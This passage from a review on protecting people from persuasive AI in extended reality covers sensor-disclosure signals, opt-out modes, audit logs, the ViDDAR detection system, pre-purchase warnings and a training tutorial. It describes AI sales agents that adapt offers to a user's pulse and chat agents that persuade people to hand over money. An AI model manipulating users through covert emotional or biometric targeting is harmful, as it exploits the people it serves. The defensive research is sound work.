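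Most of the evidence on announcements comes from outside XR. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reliably make them less persuasive. Naming a sponsor might work better because it gives people a reason to doubt the message, whereas an AI label reveals only how the message was produced. An experimenter could test this by having a virtual salesperson name its sponsor to half of its customers.

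### Making adaptation visible and optional

Wei and colleagues make three recommendations based on their VR chatbot experiment. In the experiment, a single notice told participants about the sensors but didn't show them how the readings affected the conversation.

The researchers recommend a continuous signal that shows when body data are available to an AI agent and when the agent uses them to adapt a reply. The signal should describe the flow of data, as in "This reply used your pulse", which gives the user a fact to act on. It should not guess at the user's feelings, because a message such as "You seem anxious" may be wrong and could itself make someone anxious. Users who wanted more detail could open a fuller explanation. The main risk is that people stop noticing a constant signal, particularly in a headset display that is already crowded.

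They also recommend a mode that does not use sensed data, which people could switch on at any time without losing the service. This mode would have to remove both the sensor readings and the chatbot's instructions to adapt to the user's state, because a chatbot that kept those instructions might go on guessing at that state from the user's words. Even then, the mode would not make the chatbot neutral, and it would help only people who found the switch and chose to use it. A company could discourage people from using it by making the normal mode more pleasant.

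The last recommendation is an audit log of which signals were available, when the model received them and which adaptation instructions were active. For example, a log might show that the VR shop's assistant received a customer's pulse at 14:03:20 and made its offer two seconds later. One such entry would prove little, but an investigator could use thousands of them to check whether offers consistently followed certain readings, a pattern that no single customer can see.

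A company could leave things out of its log, so outsiders would need a way to check it against the running system. A program trained by reinforcement learning may have no written instruction to record, because what it has learned lies in its internal settings. Investigators would then need a copy of the program to test with different readings. Detailed logs would also be sensitive because they would show how a person's body had reacted over months. Recording only that the model received a pulse reading, not its value, would reduce that risk but make the timing harder to interpret.

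### Software that detects misleading objects

A headset could run software that checks virtual content on the user's behalf. Xiu, Scargill and Gorlatova (2025) built such a system for AR, *ViDDAR*, which looks for problems by comparing the camera's view of the real scene with the augmented view the user sees.

ViDDAR detects virtual objects that cover something important in the real scene, such as a stop sign. An AI model that interprets images identifies the key object, and other software outlines it and calculates how much of it the virtual content hides. If at least a quarter is hidden, ViDDAR makes the virtual content more transparent. It classified 92 per cent of 306 pairs of test images correctly, and took about half a second in a phone app.

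ViDDAR also detects virtual objects that make a real one look like something else, such as a plant that makes a smart speaker resemble a flowerpot. It uses an AI model to check whether the virtual object lines up with the real one, looks realistic and gives a false impression of what the real object is or does. If all three are true, ViDDAR warns the user. The check took 9.6 seconds on average and was correct for 82 per cent of 114 image pairs.

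The published percentages imply that 44 of those pairs were misleading and 70 were harmless. ViDDAR caught 37 of the misleading pairs and wrongly flagged 13 of the harmless ones. Misleading scenes would presumably be much rarer in ordinary use. If 10 scenes in 1,000 were misleading, the same error rates would produce about 8 correct warnings and 184 false ones, and users would soon ignore the warnings.

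Xiu and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models might be faster and more accurate. However, ViDDAR looks for misleading objects only when the user requests a check, and none of the people deceived in Wang and colleagues' experiment suspected an attack at first. Automatic checks would solve that problem but would send many pictures of the user's surroundings to a remote server. The system also compares still images, so it might notice a false logo on a T-shirt but could not detect that an honest-looking offer had appeared because of the customer's pulse. Xiu and colleagues tested it on a phone and have so far shown only that using it with Quest 3 apps is feasible.

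### Warnings and training

A warning may be more useful just before a decision than at the start of a session. Wang and colleagues suggest that the headset's operating system show a warning before consequential actions, much as a phone asks for permission before an app uses the camera. Before a shopper paid for the more expensive T-shirt, the headset could display a message that the logo was virtual and both shirts were plain. The operating system would have to provide the warning, because a dishonest developer would leave it out of the app.

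Frequent warnings would be tiring, and people might dismiss them without reading. Wang and colleagues propose limiting them to actions with real consequences, but the headset would have to identify those actions. A payment is easy to detect, but a gradual change in someone's political views offers no clear moment for a warning. The researchers also recommend encouraging people to touch objects they are unsure about, since participants found touch more reliable than sight. People could check a block on a table this way, but not a person across the street.

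Training could prepare people before they encounter a persuasive system. Fan and colleagues tested a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people act as a large language model. They predict the next word, imitate example answers and choose the replies that earn the most reward, which shows them how a model learns to use emotional appeals and personal details. The researchers randomly assigned 274 adults in the United States to the tutorial or to a video about the history of AI. Each person then chatted by text with an AI agent that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money for no stated cause, or recommended a hotel.

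People who had done the tutorial had 42 per cent lower odds of being persuaded. If half of an untrained group were persuaded, about 37 per cent of a trained group would be. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a 4 per cent reduction to a 65 per cent reduction. Fan and colleagues told participants that nobody would take real money from them, so the effect on actual spending is unknown.

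The tutorial seems to have made people harder to persuade in general, since success rates fell for the charity as well as for the agent whose only goal was to get money. That could be harmful if people also became less responsive to a doctor's chatbot that encouraged them to exercise. Trained participants did show some signs of better judgement. Among those who agreed to pay, they gave more to the charity than untrained participants did ($72 compared with $63) and less to the other agent ($43 compared with $61). But training may have changed who agreed to pay, so the two groups may not be comparable. Fan and colleagues did not test how long the effect lasted.

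They also could not explain why the tutorial worked. It raised people's scores on a questionnaire about understanding AI, but those scores did not predict who resisted. It is therefore hard to know whether the benefit would carry over to a headset, where the tactic may be a pause or a glance prompted by a change in the user's pupils. Researchers could test this by repeating Wei and colleagues' experiment and giving half of the participants the tutorial before they put on the headset.
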